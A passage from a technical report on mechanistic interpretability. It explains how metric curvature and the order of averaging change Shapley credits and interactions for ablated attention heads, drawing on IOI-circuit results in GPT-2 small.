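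On this view, the large credit to head B is correct. Giving the right token a probability of 0.3% instead of 50% is a serious error, and a head that prevents ten such errors may be worth more than one that makes 990 predictions slightly better. The two heads get equal credit under mean probability because a fall from 50% to 0.3% lowers it almost as much as a fall from 50% to 0.0001%.

Loss also has a precise meaning in information theory, at least for inputs. Covert and colleagues show that if a model predicts as well as possible from whichever inputs it has, the reduction in its expected loss equals the mutual information between those inputs and the answer. An input's Shapley value is then the average information it adds to the others, which is never negative. This interpretation only partly applies to ablated components, because a transformer with half its heads replaced by averages doesn't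 make the best possible use of the rest, and some heads can make its predictions worse.

A component with high credit in loss may not be the best one to keep for another purpose. Sarpong and Commey cite counterexamples showing that the Shapley axioms don't guarantee a good choice of features, and stress that the score has to match the goal. In Kangaslahti and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, replacing layers from last to first gave the best perplexity of the orders they tried. An order chosen by KL had slightly worse perplexity but a higher overall score for classification accuracy, 0.533 compared with 0.462.

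## Averaging before or after the metric is applied

A researcher who averages loss over tokens applies the metric first and then averages. If an ablated component can receive several different replacements, the coalition's score is also an average over those replacements, since each one gives the same coalition different logits. The researcher can average the logit differences and convert the result to a probability, or convert each logit difference to a probability and then average. The two procedures give different scores, and sometimes credits with opposite signs.

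Several common ablation methods involve such an average. For resample ablation, *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) copies the ablated component's activations from a second, randomly chosen prompt. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws 16 replacement values for each of its players, which are learned features of a model's activations. An experiment that draws only one replacement per prompt still averages over replacements when it averages over many prompts. Mean ablation instead averages the activations themselves, before the rest of the model runs.

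### Two draws

Suppose a researcher ablates one head twice, with activations from two different prompts. The logit difference is 0 with one replacement and 4 with the other. With two possible answers, the scores are:

| Metric | First draw | Second draw | Average of the two | Metric at the average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.741 | 0.881 |
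| Log probability | −0.693 | −0.018 | −0.356 | −0.127 |

The last two columns differ because the probability curve bends downward above zero. Moving from 2 down to 0 costs more probability than moving from 2 up to 4 gains, so variation around 2 lowers the average. Below zero the curve bends upward, and variation raises the average. For a smooth metric g and modest variation, the gap is roughly

average of g(d) − g(average of d) ≈ ½ · g″(average of d) · variance of d

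Now suppose the logit difference is exactly 2 when the head works normally. The head then has no effect on the average logit difference, but it raises the average probability from 0.741 to 0.881, so under the probability metric it gets credit for removing variation.

### Credit for an average value

The same effect appears in Kumar and Chandran's logistic regression. The log-odds are β₀ + x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent, normally distributed features with mean zero. When a feature is absent from a coalition, they average the output over all the values that feature could take.

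Let m be the average log-odds given the known features, and s² the variance that the unknown features still contribute. The coalition scores for the three outputs are then:

- Log-odds: m
- Probability: Φ(m / √(s² + 8/π)), approximately
- Yes-or-no decision, with yes when the log-odds are at least zero: Φ(m / s), or simply 0 or 1 when both features are known

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which Kumar and Chandran also use to approximate the logistic curve. The log-odds score does not depend on the variance s², so each feature's credit under it is its own value, x₁ or x₂. The other two scores depend on m and s² together, so each feature's credit under them also depends on the other feature's value and on both variances.

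Take an applicant whose two features both equal their means, with β₀ = 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1. The formulas give:

| Known | Average log-odds | Remaining variance | Average probability | Chance of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 5 | 0.642 | 0.673 |
| Feature 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.702 | 0.841 |
| Feature 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.652 | 0.691 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 0.735 | 1 |

Learning that a feature equals its mean leaves the average log-odds at 1, so both features get zero credit in log-odds. But learning this also rules out the values that would have pulled the applicant toward a "no" decision. The credits are therefore positive in probability (0.071 and 0.021) and for the decision (0.239 and 0.089). Feature 1 gets more because learning its value removes more variance. With a negative intercept, the probability credits are negative for the same reason.

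Kumar and Chandran note that learning a feature's value both shifts the average log-odds and reduces uncertainty. Credit in log-odds includes only the shift, while credit in probability reflects both effects, so a feature with a small negative shift can still receive positive credit in probability. In the example above, lowering feature 1 to −0.1 gives it a credit of −0.1 in log-odds but about +0.05 in probability.

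### How often the outputs disagree

To measure how common such disagreements are, Kumar and Chandran simulated a million cases for each of several settings. They compared the signs of the credits, and also which feature had the largest credit in absolute size:

| Mean log-odds | Standard deviations | Signs differ: log-odds and probability | Signs differ: log-odds and decision | Top feature differs: log-odds and probability | Top feature differs: log-odds and decision |
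|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 21.63% | 0.00% | 6.95% |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 21.63% | 3.53% | 6.95% |
| 0 | 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 21.63% | 6.95% | 6.95% |
| 1 | 2 and 1 | 10.71% | 23.94% | 5.53% | 10.77% |

When the features vary little, the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range they cover, so probability agrees with log-odds. When they vary very widely, almost every case has a probability near 0 or 1, so probability behaves like the decision. When the mean is zero, the decision column is constant because multiplying all the log-odds by the same positive number changes no decision.

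Signs can differ even with a mean of zero, because the other feature's value can move the average log-odds to where the probability curve bends. The top feature can also differ, because more variable features get more credit in probability. If both features equal 1 and the intercept is zero, their log-odds credits are equal, but the more variable feature gets a probability credit of 0.223 and the other gets 0.172. Kumar and Chandran illustrate this with a loan application that is approved if the log-odds reach zero. Both features equal 0.1, but one varies widely while the other is rarely more than 0.1 from its mean. Learning the variable feature's value almost settles the decision, while learning the other's leaves it uncertain.

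The totals show the same tendency. Over the whole simulated population with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the first feature's summed absolute credit was 2.00 times the second's in log-odds, 2.19 times in probability and 2.28 times for the decision. With standard deviations of 5 and 1, the ratios were 5.00, 6.41 and 6.26. These percentages and ratios depend on the chosen model, which has two independent normal features, so they are better evidence that disagreements are possible than of how common they are elsewhere.

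### One replacement or many

Kumar and Chandran call the sign disagreements counterintuitive, since probability always rises with log-odds. The disagreements don't contradict the proof that an increasing metric preserves the signs and order of credits in an additive model, because that proof assumes one fixed replacement for each absent player. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) prove the ordering result under the same assumption in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, where each coalition combines values from a target point with values from a single reference point. They add that inserting the features from highest to lowest credit then gives the largest possible area under the curve of successive scores, in both probability and log-odds.

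With many replacements, the proof still applies to each one separately. By linearity, the credit for an average score is the average of the credits under the individual replacements. In the two-draw example, the head adds 2 to the logit difference under the first replacement and subtracts 2 under the second. Its probability credits are +0.381 and −0.101. Each credit has the same sign as the corresponding change in logit difference, but the logit changes average 0 and the probability credits average +0.140, because the curve that converts logit differences to probabilities weights the two changes differently.

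The reversal in the toy example from SHAP's documentation has the same explanation. In log-odds, feature B, which can add 100, gets its large negative credit from about 30 of the 500 replacement rows, each of which contributes −100. Feature A gets only −1 from each of about half the rows. In probability, no row can contribute anything below −0.5 for either feature, so B's 30 rows count for much less and A ends up with the more negative credit. Within any single row, log-odds and probability rank the two features the same way. Averaging log-odds avoids these reversals because the credit then depends only on the mean of the replacements, as in Lemaire and Clérot's formula for naive Bayes classifiers.

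### Which scale measures evidence

Averaging log-odds is convenient, but it doesn't always answer the right question. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, by Agus Sudjianto and Denis Burakov, appeared in October 2026 and asks how much each part of a credit record reveals about the risk of default. The paper measures evidence as a change in log-odds. If a borrower's card balances raise the estimated risk from 10% to 20%, the odds rise by a factor of 2.25, and the balances supply log 2.25 = 0.81 units of evidence. For a set S of known characteristics, the total evidence is

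V(S) = log-odds of default given S − log-odds of default in the whole population

The Shapley values of V divide the evidence in the full record among its parts. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that Shapley credits computed from a model match this division under three conditions:

- The model's probabilities are the true ones.
- The replacements for missing characteristics follow their distribution among people who share the known ones.
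- The averaging takes place in probability, and the conversion to log-odds comes afterward.

The last condition follows from how probabilities combine. Suppose half of the applicants with certain known characteristics have a 50% risk of default (log-odds of 0) and the other half have a 98.2% risk (log-odds of 4). Then 74.1% of the group will default, so the correct log-odds for the group are 1.05. The average log-odds are 2, which would imply a default rate of 88.1%. Sudjianto and Burakov use these values to prove that the two procedures can differ. Their conditions are sufficient for agreement, but the procedures may also agree in other cases.

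For a different purpose, the same paper averages in log-odds. A lender that declines an application has to give reasons, and the paper finds them by comparing the applicant with up to 50 people who narrowly passed. It calculates Shapley credits in log-odds against each person separately, then averages them. The averaged credits add up exactly to the average gap in score, but they explain only that gap, and they depend on who is in the comparison group. For one simulated applicant, the leading reason was late payments when the comparison was with a broad group of people who narrowly passed, but revolving credit when it was with people who had similar payment histories.

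Converting an average probability back to log-odds creates interactions even in an additive model. The four average probabilities in the earlier table correspond to log-odds of 0.584, 0.858, 0.628 and 1.018, which give an interaction of 0.116 although the two features add. SHAP offers this conversion as an option, with expectations in probability and credits in log-odds. According to a comment in SHAP's source code, a logistic regression gains interactions this way when there are many background samples. By default, the library replaces the conversion with a linear one to keep the credits additive.

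### Activations from other prompts

Both studies concern input features, so applying their results to attention heads is an inference. The mathematics carries over if the heads' effects on the logit difference are additive. A head's activation on the prompt under study then corresponds to a feature's value, and its activations on the replacement prompts correspond to the feature's distribution. A head whose contribution equals its average over those prompts would get zero credit when the metric is logit difference, but could get positive credit when the metric is probability, on a prompt that the model usually answers correctly.

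When several heads are ablated at once, the credits also depend on whether the heads share a replacement prompt. Suppose each of two heads adds 1 to the logit difference on the prompt under study, its replacement adds −1 or 3 with equal probability, and the rest of the model adds nothing.

| Working | Average logit difference | Average probability, separate replacement prompts | Average probability, one shared replacement prompt |
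|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2 | 0.720 | 0.558 |
| Either one | 2 | 0.741 | 0.741 |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 |

Both heads get zero credit when the metric is logit difference. When the metric is probability, each gets 0.081 if their replacements come from separate prompts and 0.161 if they come from the same prompt. The interaction is +0.118 with separate prompts, so the heads seem to cooperate, and −0.043 with a shared prompt, so they seem partly redundant. Replacements from a shared prompt are high or low together, so the logit difference varies more when both heads are missing.

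Mean ablation would give a probability of 0.881 in every row, and therefore no credit or interaction under either metric. It uses a single fixed replacement, so the proof about signs and order applies directly if the heads are additive. In a real transformer, later layers are nonlinear, so the logit difference under an average activation need not equal the average logit difference over many activations. The average can also be a poor estimate. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* calculates a separate mean for each token position from 20,000 samples, and points out that few IOI prompts reach the last positions, so the "mean" at the final position of the longest prompt is that prompt's own activation.

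For components, average probability is how often the model would produce the right token if each run used a random replacement and sampled its answer. The argument for converting that average to log-odds is weaker here than in credit scoring, because a partly ablated transformer doesn't give true probabilities given the remaining heads, and activations from an unrelated prompt don't follow the right distribution given those heads' outputs. A researcher who wants both scales can store the logits from every draw, apply each metric to each draw, and average last. Reporting the variance of the logit difference across draws would show how much the order of averaging could matter.

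Existing comparisons of ablation methods give only indirect evidence about how much the order of averaging matters. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of heads that map a token such as "Monday" to "Tuesday", found that using resampling instead of mean ablation made little difference to its results on how the heads reduce loss. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, ranking GPT-2 small's backup heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.753 with mean replacement and 0.691 with a randomly drawn activation. Switching methods changes both the order of averaging and the activations that later layers receive, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the order.

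## Telling the model's interactions from the metric's

Two heads whose effects on the logits add can still interact in probability, loss or accuracy. Heads in a transformer also change each other's outputs, so an interaction in one of those metrics can come from the model, the metric or both. Some patterns of scores rule out the metric as the cause, but for others the researcher has to work out how much the model and the metric each contribute.

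### What a change of scale can remove

An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing transformation of the score makes it disappear. The idea comes from psychology and statistics. In 1978 the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus warned that many interactions in memory experiments depend on the scale of measurement. A test might record the percentage of words people recall, while the theory is about the strength of their memories, and nobody knows exactly how the two are related.

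Epidemiologists have a similar problem. Suppose the risk of a disease is 1% with neither of two exposures, 2% with the first alone, 5% with the second alone and 10% with both. The first exposure always doubles the risk and the second always multiplies it by five, so they don't interact on a logarithmic scale. In percentage points, their interaction is 10 − 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. In a 2014 tutorial, Tyler VanderWeele and Mirjam Knol recommend reporting interactions on both scales.

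If two components, A and B, each raise the score whether or not the other is working, a change of scale can remove any interaction between them. If A alone scores higher than B alone, the coalitions from lowest to highest score are neither, B alone, A alone and both. A new scale that gives them the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps this order, and on it A always adds 2 and B always adds 1. If A and B score the same alone, the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 work. This is possible whether the original scores showed partial overlap or partial cooperation.

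Some interactions remain under any strictly increasing rescaling of the metric. If B raises the score when A is off and lowers it when A is on, no such rescaling can make B's effect the same in both cases. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) mentions a medical example in which drinking alcohol appeared to promote infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and prevent it in older ones. Full redundancy, where either component is enough, also remains. B raises the score when A is off but adds exactly nothing when A is on, and rescaling can't change this because equal scores stay equal on any scale. The same is true when both components are needed.

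Full redundancy is hard to establish from measurements, because saturation can produce similar results. If two heads each add 8 to a logit difference of −3, the probability is about 0.047 with neither head, 0.993 with either one alone, and 1.000 with both. Either head seems to be enough, even though their effects on the logit difference are exactly additive.

With three or more components, an interaction can remain under every increasing rescaling of the metric, even if every component always helps. Suppose A alone scores 2 and B alone scores 1, but A with C scores 3 and B with C scores 4. On an additive scale, A must add more than B to match the order of the scores without C, but less than B to match the order with C. In general, an increasing rescaling can make the scores additive exactly when each component can be assigned a fixed amount so that the sums of these amounts rank all coalitions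 in the same order as the scores, including ties.

An interaction that can be removed by relabeling the scores can still come from the model. In the report's first example, the logit differences for the four combinations of the name mover and S-inhibition head were 0, 2, 1 and 4, and relabeling these as 0, 2, 1 and 3 removes the interaction. But the interaction arose inside the model, because the name mover copied "Mary" more strongly when the S-inhibition head was working. When an interaction is removable, the four scores alone are not enough to tell whether it came from the model or the metric.

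### Splitting the curvature

Imagine that each of two components has a dial running from 0 (ablated) to 1 (working). Let d(s, t) be the logit difference with A's dial at s and B's at t, and let the metric be g(d). The interaction is the integral of the mixed second derivative of g(d(s, t)) over both dials, and the chain rule splits that derivative in two:

∂²g(d)/∂s∂t = g′(d) · ∂²d/∂s∂t + g″(d) · (∂d/∂s) · (∂d/∂t)

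The g′ term contains the model's curvature, which is how much turning up A changes B's effect on the logit difference. The g″ term is the metric's curvature times the product of the two components' separate effects, so it can be large even when neither component influences the other.

For the logit difference, g′ is 1 and g″ is 0, so only the model's term remains. For the other metrics, dividing both terms by g′ shows how much model curvature would have the same effect as the metric's term. With two possible answers, the ratio g″/g′ is 1 − 2p for probability and −p for log probability. Its size never exceeds 1, so at any setting of the dials, the metric's term is equivalent to a model curvature no larger than the product of the two effects. That limit is 0.01 for two heads that each add 0.1 to the logit difference, and 4 for two heads that each add 2.

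In practice, components are usually either on or off. If A alone adds a, B alone adds b, and the interaction in logit difference is c, then the interaction in the metric is

[g(d₀ + a + b) − g(d₀ + a) − g(d₀ + b) + g(d₀)] + [g(d₀ + a + b + c) − g(d₀ + a + b)]

The left bracket is what the metric would produce if the model were additive, and the right bracket is the effect of the model's own interaction. Here are the results for a = 2, b = 1 and c = 1, with two possible answers:

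| Starting logit difference | Metric | From the metric | From the model | Total interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Logit difference | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 0 | Probability | −0.159 | +0.029 | −0.130 |
| 0 | Log probability | −0.302 | +0.030 | −0.271 |
| −4 | Probability | +0.120 | +0.231 | +0.351 |
| −4 | Log probability | −0.156 | +0.620 | +0.464 |

The two heads cooperate in the model, but from a starting value of 0 they look redundant in both probability and log probability, because each metric's curvature outweighs the model's.

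### A bound on interactions in a transformer

Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive a similar formula for activation patching, using a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Inserting a head's clean output into the corrupted run measures the head's effect alone. Replacing its output in the clean run with the corrupted version measures the cost of removing it. The cost of removal minus the effect alone is the interaction between the head and its bypass, meaning everything that reaches later layers without passing through the head:

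interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and H is an average matrix of second derivatives of the final score with respect to the residual stream. The interaction is therefore at most the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the maximum curvature.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe that final score as the output metric, but as a function of the residual stream it also includes every layer after the head. Splitting its curvature as above gives

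H = average of [ g′ · ∇²d + g″ · ∇d ∇dᵀ ]

When the metric is the logit difference, the part with g″ is zero, so any remaining interaction must come from later attention heads, MLPs or normalization.

The formula also implies that similar prompts produce small interactions. To see how much this matters, they ranked all of GPT-2 small's heads by each head's effect alone and again by how much removing it hurt performance. On a grammar task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the IOI task, it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. Interactions therefore depend on the chosen baseline as well as the model.

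*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (Khemais, 2026) writes the interaction between components in two layers as the same kind of double integral. The ablation edits the model's weights, and the score is linear in the final residual stream. Khemais also derives an explicit bound on how strongly an attention head can respond to a change in one token. The bound held at all twelve sites tested in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but Khemais has not verified a bound across many layers and expects one to be loose. In that model, three of five IOI examples showed a measurable interaction.

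### Sign reversals in GPT-2 small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, and each ablated head received its output from that prompt. All effects are in logit difference, averaged over the pairs:

| Head | Role | Effect alone, in the corrupted run | Cost of removal from the clean run | Interaction |
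|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.214 | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction (helps detect the repeated name) | 0.020 | 1.082 | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 9.9 has the largest effect of any head when it acts alone, but removing it from the clean run has only about a ninth of that effect. In a game with two players, the head and its bypass, the head's Shapley value would be the average of these two effects, 1.43. Heads 8.6 and 5.5 show the opposite pattern, with almost no effect unless the rest of the model also runs on the clean prompt.

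The output softmax can't cause any of these interactions, because the logit difference is computed before it. The softmax inside each attention head may well contribute, but it is part of the model. Head 9.9's interaction could still be removable, because the head helps in both runs, but head 9.6's is not, because that head raises the average logit difference in one run and lowers it in the other.

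Ablating the three name movers reverses the effects of two other heads. In the intact model, head 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 and head 11.2, one of the backup name movers, lowers it by 0.36. Without the name movers, they raise it by 0.27 and 0.24. Applying a strictly increasing function to the average logit difference could not change the sign of a head's effect.

The heads outside the circuit, taken together, show an even larger reversal. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowers the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated. If the intact model started near the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured, it would fall to about −1.2 without the circuit, preferring the repeated name, and end near −0.1 with every head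 ablated. This makes sense if the outside heads still carry some information that favors the repeated name, which ablating them removes.

The final normalization also comes before the softmax, so using logit difference does not rule it out as an explanation. It is unlikely to explain this last result, though, because it divides by the size of the residual stream, which would have to grow roughly tenfold to shrink −1.2 to −0.1.

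Averaging over prompts can hide what happens on each one. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, the standard deviation of the effect alone was larger than the average effect. The average can even change sign when the effect on each prompt does not. Suppose ablating the name movers changes a head's effect from −3 to −0.1 on one prompt and from +0.5 to +0.64 on another. The average goes from −1.25 to +0.27, the same as for head 10.7, although the head stays harmful on the first prompt and helpful on the second. A metric that weighted these prompts differently could remove the reversal.

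Vaidyanathan and colleagues also report that on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating every head did less damage than ablating the circuit alone. On those pairs, the heads outside the circuit hurt performance once the circuit was ablated. The count does not show on how many of those pairs the same heads helped while the circuit was intact.

### Backups or a flattening scale?

Backup heads are the best-known interaction in this circuit, but the usual evidence for them is of the removable kind. *Conditional Co-Ablation* replaced head outputs with zero and measured the fall in logit difference from an intact value of 2.57:

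| Heads ablated | Sum of the falls from ablating each head alone | Fall from ablating them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Ablating all eleven heads together does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. If we treat the name movers and the backups as one player each, the logit difference is 1.27 with neither group, 2.27 with only the name movers, 2.29 with only the backups and 2.57 with both. Each group raises the logit difference whether or not the other is present, so stretching the upper part of the scale enough would make their effects additive. We can't tell from these four numbers whether the backups compensate for missing name movers or the logit difference just flattens near the top.

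The paper also found that random sets of the same size were roughly additive. This is weak evidence against flattening, because the random sets may have done too little damage for flattening to show. A better control uses the 16 groups of three heads, out of 5,000 random groups, that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the logit difference and overall effect on the output. If flattening were the only cause, ablating any of these groups should make the same backup heads more important.

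The method ranks heads by how much their effect grows after a group of heads is removed. It measures a head's effect as the squared change in all the logits, weighted by the intact model's probabilities. Removing the real name movers identified the backups with an AUC of about 0.94, while removing the matched groups gave an average of about 0.40, slightly worse than a random ranking.

Measurements inside the model support the same conclusion. Ablating the name movers raised the backups' combined direct contribution to the logit difference from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs then lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. About 80% of the growth in the backups' effects remained when normalization was frozen, so rescaling accounts for little of it.

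But the backups don't all behave alike. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the damage from removing head 10.2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the name movers were gone. For heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, which behave much like name movers, the damage changed by less than 0.02, even though all three had negative interactions with the rest of the model. So a head's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't identify which components it interacts with.

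The same paper found overlap outside the IOI task. On the task of choosing a later year, the logit difference was the average logit of the acceptable years minus that of the others. Ablating one early MLP lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating another lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107.

### Every coalition of ten heads

With only two players, most interactions are removable. A complete set of coalitions is more informative because it shows each component's effect in many contexts. Aghilar and colleagues scored all 1,024 coalitions of ten IOI heads by the negative logit difference, averaged over 30 prompts, with mean ablation. They repeated the experiment with five sets of prompts and reported each head's smallest and largest marginal contribution. With signs that make a helpful effect positive, six of the heads had these ranges:

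| Head | Role | Smallest contribution | Largest contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | 0.534 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | 0.191 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | 0.783 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | −0.041 | 0.441 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.320 | 1.815 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.222 | 1.508 |

All three name movers helped in some coalitions and hurt in others, so no strictly increasing rescaling can make these scores additive. The negative value for head 4.11 is close in size to the variation between prompt sets, so its reversal is less certain. The other six heads, including the four not shown, always helped. Their contributions varied widely, but that alone doesn't rule out the score being an increasing, nonlinear function of an additive one. The smallest and largest contributions don't show how common reversals are, because a single coalition out of 512 can set each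 one.

For each pair of heads, Aghilar and colleagues recorded the largest positive interaction (synergy) and the largest negative one (redundancy) in any context. Average synergy exceeded average redundancy among both the name movers (0.272 versus 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 versus 0.039), although a caption in the paper describes pairs with the same role as mostly redundant. Many pairs had both, so the sign of a pair's interaction can depend on which other heads are working.

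The induction head and the S-inhibition heads were the most synergistic combination, averaging 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same kind of interaction with a different ablation method. Ablating heads 5.5 and 8.6 together did 0.50 less damage than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if one head relies on information from the other. Both studies used logit difference, so their agreement does not come from the output softmax.

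### What a negative dividend means

Qu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative or Competitive?*, applied Harsanyi dividends to attention heads in language models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They grouped the heads that share keys and values, which gave eight players and 256 coalitions per layer. They ablated a group by making its attention almost uniform. They scored each coalition by the log-odds of the correct class, except on reading comprehension, where they used F1 (word overlap with the correct answer). They report that accuracy and raw logits distinguished poorly between coalitions.

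Most dividends were close to zero, a few were large and positive, and some were negative. With two classes, log-odds equal the logit difference, so the output softmax can't have created the interactions. With more classes, log-odds are somewhat nonlinear in the logits, because they combine the logits of all the wrong answers.

A dividend can be negative without any competition between heads. In the "either suffices" game, the dividend is −1 although neither component ever lowers the score. To support their interpretation of negative dividends as competition, Qu and colleagues would need to find a group of heads that lowers the score when another group is working. They also found that the total of the dividends rose after they adjusted the heads' attention. That total is always the full score minus the fully ablated score, so the rise could just mean that the intact model became more confident.

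Their method for adjusting attention leaves the group of heads with the largest dividend alone and reduces unusually concentrated attention in the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised average accuracy on eight classification tasks from 66.5% to 77.0%. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, adjusting every head, including that group, did worse than adjusting none. These results suggest that dividends are useful for choosing which heads to adjust, but they don't test whether the remaining heads compete.

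### A checking procedure

A researcher can look for both sources of interaction with one set of model runs:

1. Fix the prompts and the ablation method, run every coalition, and save the logits for each prompt before averaging.
2. Calculate every metric from the saved logits, along with the Shapley values and interactions under each.
3. List each component's smallest and largest marginal contribution in logit difference, and count the prompts on which its sign changes.
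4. Test whether one increasing curve makes the scores approximately additive.
5. Report the fully ablated and full scores under every metric, so that readers can see which part of each curve the experiment covered.

Ten heads require 1,024 runs per prompt. At standard precision, saving GPT-2's full output from these runs takes about 200 megabytes per prompt. Logit difference, probability, log probability and accuracy can be computed from just the logits of the two names, the largest logit and the logarithm of the softmax denominator, but KL divergence needs the full output.

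If two heads interact in probability but not in logit difference, the interaction comes from the metric's curvature or from changes in the logits of other tokens. Comparing probability with σ(d), the correct name's share of the two names' combined probability, separates these explanations because σ(d) depends only on the logit difference d.

For the curve test, a program can hold the curve fixed while it finds the amount for each component that best predicts the rescaled scores, then hold those amounts fixed while it finds the best increasing curve, and repeat. It also has to fix the overall spread of the rescaled scores, or it could fit them perfectly by making them all equal. *Beyond Additivity* (She) offers another method. Either way, the program should test the result on coalitions left out of the fit, because a flexible curve always fits the data used to fit it at least as well as a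 straight line does.

If the scores in logit difference fit a straight line, the components are additive on that scale. If they fit an increasing curve but not a line, the model has interactions that a change of scale can remove, such as those from normalization or a general flattening. If no increasing curve fits, at least some interactions depend on which components are present, not just on the total score. The test is uninformative for two helpful components, because a suitable curve always exists. It is stricter for ten heads, since the curve and ten amounts have to account for 1,024 scores.

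An exact version of the test checks only whether some set of amounts ranks the coalitions in the observed order. Measurement noise would almost certainly change the order of 1,024 similar scores, so it is more realistic to look for a good approximate fit. Resampling the prompts can show whether a poor fit or a reversal is larger than the noise.

### Limits, and the choice of scale

Studies of many more components have to sample the coalitions. Aghilar and colleagues point out that sampling can miss a component's worst context but can't create one that doesn't exist. So if a component's smallest contribution in a sample is negative, that is good evidence that the component sometimes hurts. If it is positive, the component may still hurt in coalitions that weren't sampled. Sampling can also miss the coalitions on which an increasing curve would fail.

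The procedure also can't separate the model's ordinary behavior from the effects of ablation. A reversal that occurs only when most of the circuit is missing is a real property of the ablated model but may be weak evidence about the intact one. Changing the replacement activations can also change the interactions, as the rank correlations on the IOI task suggest.

When a head's effect on the logit difference reverses sign, the same reversal is guaranteed only for metrics that are strictly increasing functions of the logit difference. With a full vocabulary, the probability of "Mary" is not such a function, because it also depends on the logits of other tokens. A head could change from harming to helping the choice between "Mary" and "John" while always raising the probability of "Mary".

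Some statisticians hold that no scale is privileged, so whether two components "really" interact depends on the scale chosen. In the disease example, a doctor interested in how each exposure multiplies risk would correctly report no interaction. A health official deciding whom to protect first would also be correct to treat the extra 4 percentage points as an interaction, because they represent additional cases.

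For transformers, the strongest argument for the logit difference is Heimersheim and Nanda's point that logits match the way the residual stream adds up component outputs. This makes the logit difference better than an arbitrary rescaling for studying how components build the output. But the match is only approximate, and a user who sees only the model's answers may have more reason to care about probability or accuracy. So a finding that two heads are partly redundant applies to the metric used, even when that metric is the logit difference.
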